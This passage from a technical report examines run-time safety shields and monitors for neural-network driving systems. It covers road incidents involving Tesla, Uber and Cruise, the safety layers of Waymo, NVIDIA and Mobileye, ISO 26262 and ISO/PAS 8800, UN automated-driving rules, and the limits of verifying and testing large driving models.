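Adding a second shield for the car behind does not always solve this. In the parking study, each pedestrian has a separate shield, and the car may take only actions that all the shields allow. One shield could require braking while another requires acceleration, leaving the car no permitted action. Cano Córdoba never encountered this conflict at parking speeds, where full braking was typically safe, but it could realistically happen on a motorway.

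Three cases from public roads show how interventions, or the lack of them, can go wrong. None of the systems involved was a formal shield, with a computed safe set and a proof.

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Drivers reported the braking at motorway speeds with driver assistance on, sometimes repeatedly in one trip. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries at the time. The case is a reason for shield designers to count unnecessary overrides as carefully as missed ones, and to include vehicles behind the car in their tests.

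Suppressing doubtful interventions can be worse than making them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a rule meant to reduce false alarms delayed braking for one second.

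Even after that second, the system was not designed to brake at full force if it could no longer avoid the collision. Instead, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s when the system recognised the danger. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have prevented the collision but would have more than halved the impact speed. Braking in a dangerous state is therefore still worthwhile. Any delay meant to filter out false alarms also has to count towards a shield's response time.

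A fallback can also injure someone directly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise told NHTSA in a recall notice the following month that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was.

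Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but only if no one is under or against the car, so the shield has to check for this first. After a collision, the car is outside the safe set and probably outside the model too, so a proof that the shield prevents collisions doesn't cover what the car should do next.

A map of the driving network's unsafe regions would not have helped in the Uber or Cruise case, because the reported faults lay in object classification, the rule that delayed braking, and the response after a collision. It also would not reveal that an emergency-braking system reacts to objects that are not there. However, engineers can use the map to choose situations where the shield is likely to override the network, then simulate them with a car close behind to see whether the override would cause a crash.

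## Run-time safety checks in cars on the road

Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye each describe a safety layer that works alongside a learned driving system. These designs are much like academic shields and Simplex systems. But the companies mostly publish general descriptions, while research papers usually report how often a shield intervened and what its designers proved.

### What the companies describe

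In Waymo's driverless taxis, a generative model plans a trajectory, and a separate program in the car then checks it. In its August 2026 post, Waymo writes that this validation layer compares every trajectory with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. The layer also uses AI, including reinforcement learning. Waymo does not explain what the car does after a rejection. It might take the next-best trajectory, a stored fallback or an emergency stop. A poor choice can injure someone, as the Cruise accident showed.

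If a network took in camera images and output only steering commands, a separate checker would need its own perception software to find distances and speeds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's model also outputs the objects around the car and the layout of the road, and that these outputs make it possible to validate trajectories during the drive.

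However, the part of the model that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the validation layer relied only on the model's outputs, neither the plan nor the check would account for a pedestrian the model had missed. Waymo calls the layer independent, but neither post explains whether it detects road users separately from the model.

NVIDIA supplies driving software to carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz for the CLA, a production car with driver assistance. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end AI driver and a classical safety stack that run in parallel, with redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's Halos safety functions follow fixed rules and include automatic emergency braking and collision warning.

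According to a Stellar Moments summary of a 2026 keynote by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a policy and safety evaluator lets the AI drive when confidence is high and switches to the classical stack when it is low. This resembles the Simplex design, but Simplex switches when the car might leave the states from which the safe controller can still prevent a collision.

Confidence is a poor substitute for that rule if it only measures how far the network's score for one action exceeds its scores for the others. The example network from the verification section wrongly keeps its speed at gaps of 55 to 68.75 metres when both cars drive at 30 m/s. It scores keeping speed one point above braking at 56 metres, but 13 points above at 68 metres. An evaluator that relied on this difference would leave the network in control at 68 metres, where keeping speed is still unsafe. NVIDIA's evaluator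 may use a better measure, but Kani's article does not give the switching rule.

Mobileye states that its own safety formula, RSS, forms the basis of its driving policy, so RSS helps to shape the car's plan as well as to limit it. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) describes the safety architecture that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, presented that year. RSS covers planning errors, such as misreading another driver's intentions, while separate methods deal with three other types of error. In May 2026, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for cars that drive without human supervision in a defined area, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety*.

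| Company | What the check examines | What follows a rejection | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Each planned trajectory | Not stated | Crash statistics, general description |
| NVIDIA (Mercedes-Benz CLA) | Confidence in the AI driver, by the keynote summary | The classical stack drives | Crash-safety rating, certificates for parts of the system |
| Mobileye | Distances and planned behaviour, by RSS | The response RSS prescribes, such as braking | Formula, certificate for the approach |

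Outsiders can use Mobileye's formula to calculate when a car should brake if they know its assumed values. The formula does not prove anything about the learned parts of the system. Waymo's two posts and Kani's article contain no formal guarantees, verification results for a network, or override rates.

Override rates would be particularly informative because they would show how much a car depends on its shield, which crash statistics for the complete car cannot. In the research described earlier, shields replaced between 0.09 and 63 percent of actions. A car near the lower figure mostly drives safely by itself, while one near the upper figure depends on its shield for most of the journey.

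### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Some developers want to rely more on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. This approach is attractive because engineers do not have to decide in advance which information matters. Waymo partly agrees. It has replaced many specialised models with fewer, larger ones so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant.

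Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He argued that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo a mistake by reloading. The article contains no figures from Waymo's comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo advocates also favour Waymo because of its long head start.

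A car can use both an end-to-end network and a separate safety check, as NVIDIA's system does. The Axios article does not report that Tesla, Wayve or Waabi rejects such a check. It describes a wider disagreement about whether better AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving, including whether cameras alone are enough and whether a car needs high-definition maps.

### Splitting a safety requirement under ISO 26262

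ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, gives engineers a reason to put a simple monitor next to a complex controller. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D, based on how severe the possible harm is, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how well people could still control the situation. Requirements below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management, or QM.

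Few engineers would expect to develop a large neural network to ASIL D. The standard allows them to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, in one of three ways:

| Complex driving channel | Monitor |
|---|---|
| QM | ASIL D |
| ASIL A | ASIL C |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |

Each part must be able to meet the original requirement without the other. Suppose the requirement is that the ego car never carries out an action that could take it out of the safe set. With the split in the top row, the shield must ensure this whatever the network proposes. The engineers can then use almost any network, and they don't need a map of its unsafe regions to meet this requirement.

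Verification-guided shielding fits badly with this split. If the shield is off in certified regions, only the network enforces the requirement there, so ordinary quality management is no longer enough for the network. The engineers would also need ASIL D evidence for the map of certified regions, the program that looks up the current input in that map, and the verifier that produced the regions. Leaving a simple shield on all the time is much easier to justify.

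The hardest condition to meet is that the network and the monitor fail independently. In a hypothetical car where each fails once in 10,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. But if 1 percent of the failures had a shared cause, such as a camera blinded by low sun, both would fail together about once in a million hours. That is 100 times as often, even though each part is as reliable as before. This is why it matters whether a trajectory checker has its own sensors and perception software.

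ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a program that departs from its specification. A network that follows other cars too closely because its training contained few emergency stops may be working as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Kani reports that NVIDIA's operating system for cars, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D. This is useful evidence about the software a driving network runs on, but not about the network's driving decisions.

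### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by systematic errors or by an AI component's inadequate outputs, such as those of a network that follows too closely. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

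The document describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO's summary, does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. One chapter covers the choice of AI technology and gives examples of architectural and development measures, and another covers data. A shield is an architectural measure, and a map of unsafe regions could serve as evidence about the network. The specification provides a framework for the safety argument, but the manufacturer still has to choose and defend the methods.

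### The UN regulation on automated driving

The first UN rules for fully automated driving are nearly in force. A UN forum approved them in June 2026 in two votes, because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. CTV News reported that the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

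The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, depends on each country's own legislation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), member countries are expected to start adopting all or part of it in their national rules, and must give notice if they cannot.

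NHTSA's list of the contents includes requirements for driving, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, the test environment and monitoring after deployment. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. No item on NHTSA's list prescribes a shield or verification of a neural network.

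An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must explain how they apply this comparison, and the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume any one approach is better. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This lets manufacturers use a proof about a shield as evidence, but it may also make different companies' evidence hard to compare.

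The rules exclude driver assistance, so they do not apply to a car such as the CLA while a human driver is responsible. European Union law on fully automated vehicles already requires manufacturers to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant situations throughout its lifetime.

In October 2026, Japan proposed that the next phase of UN rulemaking examine whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs, an index of regulatory documents, also lists a Dutch proposal for an AI management system, which would regulate how a company develops, tests and updates its models without requiring a new approval for each update. That would suit companies that retrain often, but it would leave them to decide when old verification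 results no longer apply. The working group for this second phase is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its proposals by January 2029.

### From 32 neurons to ten billion parameters

Prebet and colleagues listed all the unsafe regions of their retrained highway network. The network takes the positions and speeds of at most five cars as input and has two layers of 16 neurons, with fewer than 1,000 parameters in total. Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's open driving model for researchers, has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. That is at least ten million times as many as the highway network has.

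The models that run in cars may be smaller than Alpamayo 1. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then transfers their abilities to smaller "student" models that are fast enough for the car. Its posts do not give the size of either. Even a model a thousand times smaller than Alpamayo 1 would have 10 million parameters, far more than any network in the studies described here that has a complete list of unsafe regions.

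The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. For a network with 25 inputs, halving the range of each input once splits the input space into about 34 million boxes. For a black-and-white image of a million pixels, the number of boxes has about 300,000 digits.

Sampling avoids part of this problem because the number of samples ε-ProVe needs per box does not depend on the size of the network. Engineers could divide up a few properties of a simulated scene, such as the gap between two cars and their speeds, instead of all possible images. A simulator would turn each sample into a short video for the driving model. With 10,000 boxes and 3,500 samples in each, this would take 35 million runs. If each run takes a tenth of a second, that is about 40 days on one processor, or less than a day on 50.

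This proposal is only an illustration. It would produce a statistical map of one traffic situation for the complete driving model, but the map would hold only for the simulator's images. A different road surface, a trailer or low sun could change the model's action at the same gap and speeds. Each added property multiplies the number of boxes, so the method could cover car following but not traffic in general.

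### Smaller parts that engineers can analyse

The checker is the best candidate for formal analysis. A rule that compares a gap with the RSS distance involves only a few numbers, and Prebet and colleagues have shown how to prove such a rule safe for every permitted braking manoeuvre. NVIDIA's rule-based functions should be easier to analyse than its AI driver for the same reason. Waymo's checker is harder to analyse because it contains AI, but engineers could still separate its fixed physical limits from its learned judgements and prove that the judgements can never overrule the limits.

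Another option is a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. For two cars in one lane, it needs only the gap between them and their speeds. But with ten road users and four numbers for each, it has 40 inputs, and halving each input's range once gives about a trillion boxes. A complete map is therefore realistic only for simple situations. Engineers could instead use a verifier to check particular situations, for example whether the planner ever accelerates towards a stationary car ahead.

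The last layers of a large network can also be small enough to analyse, as with Audi's network and the robot controllers, but a proof about those layers does not cover what the earlier layers fail to detect.

### Evidence from simulation and the road

For the complete system, companies rely mainly on simulation and experience. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other cars react to its car. In a replay of recorded traffic, a car behind would follow its recorded path even if the simulated Waymo car braked. An AI "Critic" picks out poor driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo then generates better alternatives for these situations, trains on them and tests the result in simulation before release.

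Unlike a uniform division of the input space, this loop searches where failures are likely. It can also find problems that no one has written into a safety property, such as uncomfortable braking. But the Critic may miss the same things as the driver, since both derive from the same underlying model. The results also depend on the simulator, which is presumably why the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test methods are credible.

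Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but even many miles can provide little evidence about rare situations. If one kind of cut-in occurs once in a million miles, 200 million miles include about 200 examples. Even if the car handled all of them safely, its true failure rate in such cut-ins could be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The miles also come from many software versions, so the evidence for the current one is weaker.

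Engineers would learn faster from logged overrides than from crashes. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and its shield intervenes once every 10,000 miles. Engineers then have 200 cases a week in which the network proposed an action that the shield classified as unsafe. They can replay each case in simulation with the shield off to find out whether a crash would have followed. The log has a serious gap, however, because if the network and the shield both miss a pedestrian, the shield does not intervene and nothing is recorded.

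Near misses can fill part of that gap. In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, the European Commission tested simple warning signs on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time (a score of 0.883), and time to collision did so about 83 percent of the time (0.832). Guessing would score 0.5. Crashes are so rare that most alarms based on either measure would still be false, so the measures are better suited to comparing software versions across a fleet than to triggering the brakes.
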